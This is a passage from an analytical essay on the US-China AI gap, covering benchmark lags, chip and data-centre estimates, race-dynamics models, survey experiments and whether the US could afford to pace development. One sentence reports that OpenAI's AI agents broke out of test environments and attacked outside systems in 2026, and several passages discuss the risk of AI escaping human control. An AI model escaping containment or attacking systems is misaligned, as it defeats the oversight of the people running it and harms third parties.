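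The measured gap can vary between tests within a single field. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, slightly above two leading American models. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks it scored 54.4 per cent, against 78 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a six-hour trial it completed 130 such tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' headline, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), is fair for the first test but not for the other two. Z.ai also ran the comparison itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found the previous version, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cybersecurity.

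Public tests probably make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that companies train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. But the analysis included only eight private tests, so the difference could also come from the skills those tests happened to cover.

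The published lag counts only released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Axios reports that some American companies are slowing their releases over security risks. Each delay makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Chinese companies have private models too, and Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap therefore "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

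Copying makes the lag misleading in a different way. Anthropic attributes the small gap to loopholes in export controls and to distillation of American models. If Anthropic is right, a three-month lag accurately describes the two sides' products but is a poor guide to how fast Chinese companies could advance alone, or whether they could ever take the lead.

The next year may test Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI announced new defences against distillation in October and November 2026, according to links in Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026). In November the US government also acted against smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, expects these steps to extend the American lead, now three to six months, to nine months. If the defences work and Chinese models are still three months behind in late 2027, copying cannot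 have been the main reason they kept up.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Analysts usually measure a country's computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is the number of operations it can perform each second divided by the number for Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5.

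Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips and gives the United States 14.3 million to China's 4.6 million at the end of 2025, a lead of about three to one. But an American B300 does more than three times the work of a Chinese 910C. Both countries own a mixture of chips, but if all the American ones were B300s and all the Chinese ones 910Cs, the same totals would give the United States a lead of about ten to one in computing capacity. In the autumn of 2026 Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put that lead at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at nine to one.

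An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed but does not account for memory, the connections between chips or idle time. National totals also depend on guesses about smuggling.

Satellites provide a check on single sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They did it in four steps:

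- From satellite images they counted and measured the cooling units on each building, which show how much heat it can get rid of and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
- They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the coloured smear that a turning fan leaves in an image. Three of the four buildings were running.
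- From Huawei's sales they worked out which chips it could have installed, assuming four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
- They converted these into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even the top of the range for Horinger would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's.

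The method is better than the one American analysts used for Soviet bombers, which inferred production from a factory's floor space. Horinger has a third group of buildings nearly identical to the others, and an estimate based on floor space would have included them. Cottier and Bye left them out because they have too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry that tracks the site, mentions a report that the campus might grow to 50 buildings, but its projection includes only the one new building under construction.

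The estimate still depends on knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images can't show. China could also have a larger site that nobody has found, although Cottier and Bye searched the main regions and found only two sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei's sales make a very large hidden site less likely. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, the better of the two, their combined capacity would have been about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, roughly that of Colossus 2 alone.

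Somala and Bye (2026) compare production instead in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They multiply the number of chips each company makes by the computing power of each chip, and find that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei. This gap is much wider than the nine-to-one gap in existing stock because China's stock includes chips it bought from Nvidia.

Production is a better guide to future computing power than the existing stock of chips, as long as China cannot buy chips elsewhere. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of about 100 to 1 in computing power if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory. But the US could quickly improve China's position by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations,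 a think tank that opposes such exports, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

China is ahead in electricity. In 2025 OpenAI called the difference the "electron gap", a phrase that supported its case for more American power stations. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap, but that depends on having chips to use the power. Epoch AI expects the power used by Horinger's computers to double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while their computing capacity rises by only about three-quarters, so the site's electricity use would overstate its growth in computing capacity.

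Use of AI across the economy may matter most in the long run, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A survey that counts companies using AI treats a firm whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot the same as one that runs its production line with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's for about a decade, while catching up in chips and putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than the Americans. The Cipher Brief article argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Chips also affect how widely AI can be used, because each copy of a model needs computing capacity to run. Parrack calculates that with models of equal quality, the United States could put about nine times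 as many AI workers as China into its economy and armed forces.

### What China is trying to do

China's national AI strategy does not mention AGI, but some Chinese companies talk about trying to achieve it, and Brookings names DeepSeek and Alibaba among them. Both the companies' statements and the strategy's omission of AGI are weak evidence of actual goals. Saying that it is building AGI may help a company attract engineers and investors, and a government that expects foreigners to read its plans may leave AGI out of them.

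Spending is harder to fake. Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years comes to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. This difference isn't strong evidence that Alibaba's aims are modest, because Chinese developers may be spending less than they would like. Chan told Congress that they are short of chips and that many are short of capital.

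A better indicator would be how a company with limited computing capacity divides it between training more powerful models and serving customers, but outsiders can rarely find this out. According to Huawei's documents, the servers at Horinger suit both purposes, so even a perfect count of the chips there would not show how they are used.

If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, their reasons may also be hard to infer. American advisers may conclude that the government now treats AI as a strategic weapon, and they might be right, but the companies may also want to prevent misuse or to sell their models rather than give them away. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, a precaution an American company might take with a model that is good at hacking.

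### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2023 the researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China's AI prowess was an illusion and that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was hard to reconcile with the first claim. By Raschka's method it was 130 days behind the American model it matched, so the claim was wrong if "illusion" meant that China could not get close. The second claim has not been properly tested, because the United States did not regulate its developers heavily. Chinese models have still not overtaken the leading American ones on any of the general indexes.

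Forecasters who expected China to catch up were also wrong. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a RAND commentary from spring 2025, predicted that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months. The commentary slightly overestimated China's progress, but it rightly argued that the more important American advantage was in chips.

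In June 2026 a popular chart showed the gap between open-weight and proprietary models narrowing. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended the trend to predict the day the gap would reach zero. On 3 December Raschka, using a related index, found a gap of 93 days. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks and found a steady lag of just under five months, which proved a better guide than the trend line.

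Graylin writes that estimates of the gap have shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Some of that narrowing is surely real, but it may not continue. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, though Raschka's method puts Kimi K3.1 Pro closer still, at 64 days. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* reported that some people in the Chinese industry were playing down hopes of pulling ahead.

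Many warnings cannot be checked. California's governor vetoed the state's AI safety bill, for example, so nobody will know whether it would have let China take the lead.

### Could the United States afford to slow down?

The size of the gap became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for pacing. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought coordinated pacing was possible without the United States losing its lead. In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before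 using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause.

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) answered calls for a slowdown by arguing that it would help Beijing. He cited Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons and would gain from a faster build-up. Brose argued that if the Soviets had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by producing more. With AI that improves itself, he said, falling behind might make it "impossible for you to ever catch up".

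If that is right, China ought to be in serious trouble, since it is already behind. Yet its models have stayed within a few months of the American ones since early 2025. Brose could answer that self-improvement has only just begun and that small leads will now start to grow. But that would favor the United States, which is ahead. His argument is therefore a good reason for the United States to keep its lead, but a weaker reason to treat any slowdown as losing it.

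In October Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that people who expect pacing to let China win have misread China's capabilities. The comparison is apt in that the Americans who feared falling behind in 1960 were also ahead. But the missile forecasters had almost no direct evidence of deployed missiles, whereas anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. The Soviet Union had four launchers, while China's models are only a few months behind the best. The missile gap is therefore a close parallel to claims that China has already overtaken the United States, but a poor one to the claim that China could do so if American companies stopped for long enough.

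Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, accepts that the American lead in models is only a few months but argues that the US has room to pace AI development anyway, because its lead in computing capacity is several years. He also thinks a steadier pace might not slow development much. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems.

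In Parrack's main argument, China has one unit of computing capacity and the United States has nine. If China puts half its unit into research and the Americans match it, China has half a unit left for running AI and the United States has eight and a half, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each had to match China, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. He estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the computing capacity of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, so he is in effect assuming that four times the capacity doubles the speed. If speed rose with the cube root of capacity instead, the company's research would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

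Parrack lists three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its computing capacity while the United States could not. If three American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have three times as much as a pooled Chinese project. The second is that export controls might fail, and the H200 calculation shows that Washington could also give away much of its advantage by choice. The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Because the measurements are uncertain, a government could believe it is seven months ahead when it is only three, and slow down for too long.

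A simple calculation shows how much depends on that number. Assume that Chinese developers keep advancing at the speed both countries have kept so far, while the Americans slow down until the two are level:

| American speed | A 3-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 12 months | 28 months |

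The Americans give up the same amount of progress in every row. Working at half speed for six months loses three months of progress, as does working at three-quarter speed for a year. On these assumptions, a country can delay its AI by no more than its lead, so neither lead is long enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A single 90-day halt would use up almost all of Raschka's 93 days. Amodei's proposal would use up less, since it would only keep a new model out of research for 90 days while other work continued.

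The assumption about Chinese speed is the most doubtful. If Parrack is right about research, Chinese developers working alone would advance at about 53 per cent of the American pace, and the Americans could halve their pace for years and stay ahead. In practice the lag has stayed fairly steady, so Chinese companies have been keeping up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Either computing capacity matters less than Parrack thinks, or copying and foreign chips have made up the difference. In the second case, an American slowdown would also slow China, because there would be fewer new models to copy.

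China's government could treat an American slowdown as an opportunity and pool its chips, or it could agree to slow down too. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September talks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American pacing is worthwhile even without China, but should become international as early as possible.

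The table also counts China catching up as a defeat for the United States. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead has to cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. The three-month figure comes from general tests and the seven-month figure from cybersecurity, so both can be true at once. After a four-month US halt, China might be ahead in general ability but still behind in hacking, and have far fewer chips than the United States for running its models.

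Finally, the calculation assumes that China has to do the work itself. If Chinese spies stole the files of the best American model, they could immediately eliminate a lead of three or seven months. Parrack thinks American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state, and he sees time to improve their security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

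## Models and experiments on believing in a race

Many people in Washington say that the United States is in a race and cannot slow down. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that saying so is itself a risk. It considered the dangers of both race framing and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The essay series from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) repeated the warning.

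Race framing can do harm in this way only if people who believe they are in a close race take more risks than they otherwise would, and if hearing about a race makes people believe there is one or want to race. Mathematical models and a laboratory game bear on the first condition, and survey experiments bear on the second.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

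A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the other team must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The other team will therefore hold back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

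This matches the formula in the paper. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same result as a special case of a more general model. It also shows that the other team chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety level, which leaves that team just short of winning.

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. If both teams believe that the lead is only 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though neither team's capability has changed.

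Armstrong and colleagues do not consider mistaken beliefs, but the same formulas show what would happen if both teams shared one. In this table the true lead is always 0.4, enmity is 0.8 and the leader wins ties:

| What both teams believe | Leader's safety | Other team's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is 0.4 ahead (true) | 0.50 | 0.10 | Leader | 50% |
| Leader is 0.2 ahead | 0.25 | 0.05 | Leader | 75% |
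| Leader is 0.6 ahead | 0.75 | 0.15 | Other team | 85% |
| Leader is 0.2 behind | 0.05 | 0.25 | Leader | 95% |

Complacency is also dangerous, because a leader that overestimates its lead takes so much care that a reckless rival overtakes it. The worst mistake in the table resembles the missile gap, in which the side that was ahead believed it was behind. But Khrushchev knew the truth, whereas in the table both sides are wrong.

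These results depend on Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that skimping on safety always makes a team faster and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Nobody has measured how many months of lead correspond to 0.2, or how much enmity there is between Washington and Beijing. The model shows how a belief about the gap could make a race more dangerous, but not that such a belief has done so.

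### Does more information make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams may be safer if they know less. Suppose neither of two teams knows even its own capability, which lies between 0 and a maximum µ. Both choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between the teams. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e). With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.8, both teams choose a safety level of 0.625.

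Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, enmity 0.8 | µ = 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 59% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. Either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a risky winner is likely only when both teams are weak. If the teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks when the race is close. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. In the first column, five teams that knew nobody's capability would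 have a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

This may be consistent with Belfield's argument that accurate information about Germany and the Soviet Union would have been very valuable, despite the apparent contradiction. Teams in the model that know nothing have no opinion about who is ahead, so they don't represent a government that wrongly believes it is behind, as American officials did in 1960. Telling such a government the truth may well reduce the danger.

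Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Open Philanthropy helped to fund, relaxed the earlier model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model a higher score only improves a country's chances, and how much it does so depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. If one country's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 55 per cent when m is 1 and 77 per cent when m is 6. As m grows without limit, that chance approaches 100 per cent, as in the earlier model.

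In this model, openness about capabilities has two opposite effects. Countries may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. The second effect is stronger only when small leads decide the race, which a higher m represents. In the plotted example, knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

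Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when developers are improving a familiar technology and know how effort turns into results. That describes much of recent AI progress, although developers still lose months to failed training runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the Americans became more secretive and spent far more.

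Emery-Xu and colleagues give mixed evidence on openness. Sputnik publicly revealed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried their own satellite. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, built six bombs by 1990 and did not set off a regional race. They also use the missile gap as a case in which secrecy led the United States to build too much, but the build-up continued after the government learned the truth. The build-up also involved buying more missiles, which is different from taking fewer precautions in developing one.

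The model predicts less safety when the loser can cause a disaster too. If winner and loser affect the danger equally, enmity is 0.8 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 60 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner mattered, unless it would have chosen the maximum. Each bears the full loss of speed from its own caution, but its rival can undo part of the benefit. This seems closer to AI than the original assumption that only the winner matters, since a company that is second in a race can still release a dangerous AI model.

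Other models suggest that fear of a catastrophe may not restrain racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concerns a race in which a disaster harms every player equally, whoever causes it. Each player compares deploying its AI now with letting the rival deploy first. The expected harm from the disaster appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out, so both deploy earlier than would be best for them jointly. An extra penalty for the player that deploys an unsafe system would restore some caution. Verification is a less reliable remedy, because it slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

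The cancellation depends on believing that the rival will deploy if you do not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a model in which two countries choose once between racing and a moratorium, and self-interest can favour the moratorium. In a discussion of possible extensions, the paper notes that greater uncertainty about the gap between them makes a moratorium stable in more cases. A confident announcement that the rival is three months behind, even an accurate one, might therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

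In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not always gamble on a risky technology. If it is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap reduces the danger in that model when hostility is low and increases it when hostility is high. The same estimate of the gap could therefore imply less danger or more, depending on how hostile the two governments are to each other.

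### Do people behave like this?

Researchers have tested part of this reasoning in a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how many rounds the race would last. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. The unsafe choice also had a larger immediate payoff but exposed the player to a private risk. A player one step behind an opponent who kept choosing safe development needed two unsafe rounds to catch up.

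Players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain this. The result supports the idea that a person's position in a race affects how much care they take. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were also more likely to make one later.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim about words. The experimenters put the players in a real race, and those who fell behind really were behind. A better test would show some players a false score. Each player also risked only their own loss, whereas people who worry about AI mostly fear a disaster that would harm everyone. The cancellation argument suggests that players might be even less careful if the loss fell on both of them, but testing that would require another experiment.

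Surveys come closer to testing the effect of language. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes an experiment in which everyone first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

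- the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official;
- the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many people apparently saw no conflict between competing and cooperating.

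Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions. According to the chapter, it reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. The experiment could not show whether race framing itself matters, because everyone, including the people who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning. It tested the effect of adding an argument to a race framing, and did not compare the framing with a neutral description of the same facts.

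The result for the Musk article is also less certain than it looks, because the Hawking article gave the same warning about war and had no clear effect. The difference could come from the speaker, the appeal to humanity or chance.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a newer paper, reports a pilot experiment with 42 people on how a scenario of national conflict over AI affects expectations. The average estimated probability that the United States and China would at some point robustly pause AI development together rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and the estimate for a jointly monitored research project rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Chance could easily produce such differences in a sample this small, but they suggest that frightening people about a race might make them expect more cooperation.

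Polls can measure how many people believe China leads in AI, but they cannot show what caused the belief. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June. Thirty-six per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The best American models were in fact a few months ahead. People who used AI chatbots were just as likely as others to put China first, so using the technology does not seem to correct the belief.

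Public support for winning depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interprets this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. But respondents could give a high rating without giving up anything else. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters that made them choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China.

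RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND attributes the worry to people's general views of China. If so, changing how officials talk about AI might do little to reduce the worry.

### Counting the language of competition

Another approach is to count how often people describe AI as a competition. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, used news articles from 2012 to 2019 to train software to find such descriptions. CSET supplied the articles and helped develop the guidelines that human annotators followed to mark them before the training.

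| Source | Articles mentioning AI | Articles with a competition frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8% |
| Foreign Affairs | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| LexisNexis database | 9,984 | 649 | 7% |

Fewer than one article in fourteen described AI as a competition, a smaller share than Washington's attention to the race might suggest. The share describing a race between countries must be even lower, because the definition of competition also covers companies. For example, it covers a sentence saying that a Chinese firm often beats Facebook in speech-processing contests. It excludes sentences about the US-China trade war unless they concern AI.

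When two annotators marked the same text independently, they agreed on 97 per cent of articles and 87 per cent of paragraphs. Only about 7 per cent of the paragraphs contained a frame, so two people marking that share at random would also agree about 87 per cent of the time. If the published figure is a simple percentage, with no correction for chance, the paragraph counts are much less reliable than the article counts.

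These totals combine eight years, so they cannot show whether competition language became more common, and they end before Congress's commission on AI published its final report. Even perfect counts would not show whether the language influenced policy. A phrase in one senator's briefing may matter more than the same phrase in a thousand articles. If competition language and military spending rose together, journalists might have been describing a policy change they did nothing to cause.

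### Which mistake would cost more?

A government usually has to act before it knows whether its rival is sprinting. It can make two mistakes: sprinting when the rival is not, as happened with the German bomb, or holding back when the rival is. Call the cost of a needless sprint N, the cost of a missed race M and the probability that the rival sprints p. If the right choice costs nothing, sprinting has an expected cost of (1 − p)N and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Sprinting is cheaper when

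p > N / (N + M).

If a needless sprint means a loss of 10 and a missed race a loss of 90, racing is the better choice once the chance that China is sprinting exceeds 10 per cent. This is the strongest case for racing on weak evidence, because an adviser has to show only that the chance is above that threshold. A security dilemma could also start easily, since each government would need only a modest suspicion of the other.

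If p is 20 per cent, the expected cost is 8 for sprinting and 18 for holding back. A source that could say for certain what the rival was doing would prevent both mistakes, so it would be worth up to 8.

The threshold changes if sprinting could itself cause a disaster. Let q be the extra probability of losing control of AI because of the sprint, and D the cost if that happens. Sprinting now costs qD more, whatever the rival does, and the threshold becomes (N + qD) / (N + M). Suppose that losing control would cost 300, a little over three times as much as losing the race:

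| Extra risk of losing control | Sprint only if the rival's sprint is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 100% |

Once the extra risk reaches 30 per cent, sprinting never has the lower expected loss, even if the rival is certain to be sprinting. If losing control would mean human extinction, D might be thousands of times larger than M, and a tiny extra risk would rule out a sprint. In the dispute over the entente strategy, someone who most fears permanent authoritarian rule would put M much higher, and evidence about China cannot settle that disagreement.

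One objection to the table is that a rival's sprint may bring the danger anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, acknowledges this argument. If a second sprint added nothing to the danger, the extra 10 per cent risk would matter only when the rival was holding back, and the threshold would be 31 per cent instead of 40. A second sprint probably does add to the danger, because it would leave the first country to sprint less time to be careful.

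The calculation also treats the rival's decision as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a rival is much less likely to race if its opponent holds back, so a country that sprints because it believes in a race could start one. If an American sprint provoked a Chinese one, the calculation would no longer count the American sprint as a mistake, so provoking the race would make sprinting look like a better decision.

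Correcting this requires a separate loss for a race that both sides run. Suppose that loss is 40, including any risk of disaster, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of sprinting whatever the United States does. The average loss is still 18 from holding back, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 from sprinting, which is slightly better. If an American sprint raises the chance of a Chinese one to 60 per cent, the average loss from sprinting is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28, which is clearly worse. A government would therefore need to estimate how China would react to an American sprint as well as what China is doing now.

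### Racing for safety or stability

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even for the country that started it. That country might lose. The race might also cause a war, because AI is hard to count and each side could think it would win. A government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues do not think this very likely at present, since leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They worry most that AI might escape human control altogether.

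They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control. Schmidt and Wang had both helped to spread the idea of a race, so believing in one evidently does not stop people from seeing its dangers.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of building a lead and using part of it for safety, because in the model a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But the model's leader starts out ahead, while the United States would have to gain its lead by racing, and China might race harder in response.

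Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the government would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume China would not attack while losing. They would prefer that the United States share methods for making AI safe, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these methods would help whether or not China is racing, though some safety research might also make a rival's AI more capable.

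Another argument for speed is that it could improve stability. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, a faster and more open race would shorten the dangerous period before AGI. AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction, and so avoid wars that neither wanted.

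Kreps sees ignorance as the danger because she is worried about wars that start from misjudgment. Armstrong and colleagues are worried about accidents that happen because developers hurry, and they find ignorance safest. Openness could make such wars less likely but such accidents more likely, so a government would have to decide which it feared more.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the problem. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. The companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test one. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. These examples mostly concern competition between companies, so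 they support the claim that racing reduces caution better than the claim that talk about China does.

Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, and she admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its progress while its rival hides. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. OpenAI's silence about how o1 worked suggests that it can. But governments would not have to rely entirely on voluntary disclosure. Kreps suggests watching signs such as energy use, which analysts have already estimated from satellite images for Huawei's site at Horinger.

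## Tests of safeguards for advisers

Governments could try to prevent another missile gap by changing how advisers work. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly with forecasts of elections and wars, invented intelligence problems and guesses about jars of coins. Few of the tests concern a rival's weapons or AI, so even the good results may not apply to those subjects.

### Probabilities and scores

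Vague wording can mislead even a president. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent, but they wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

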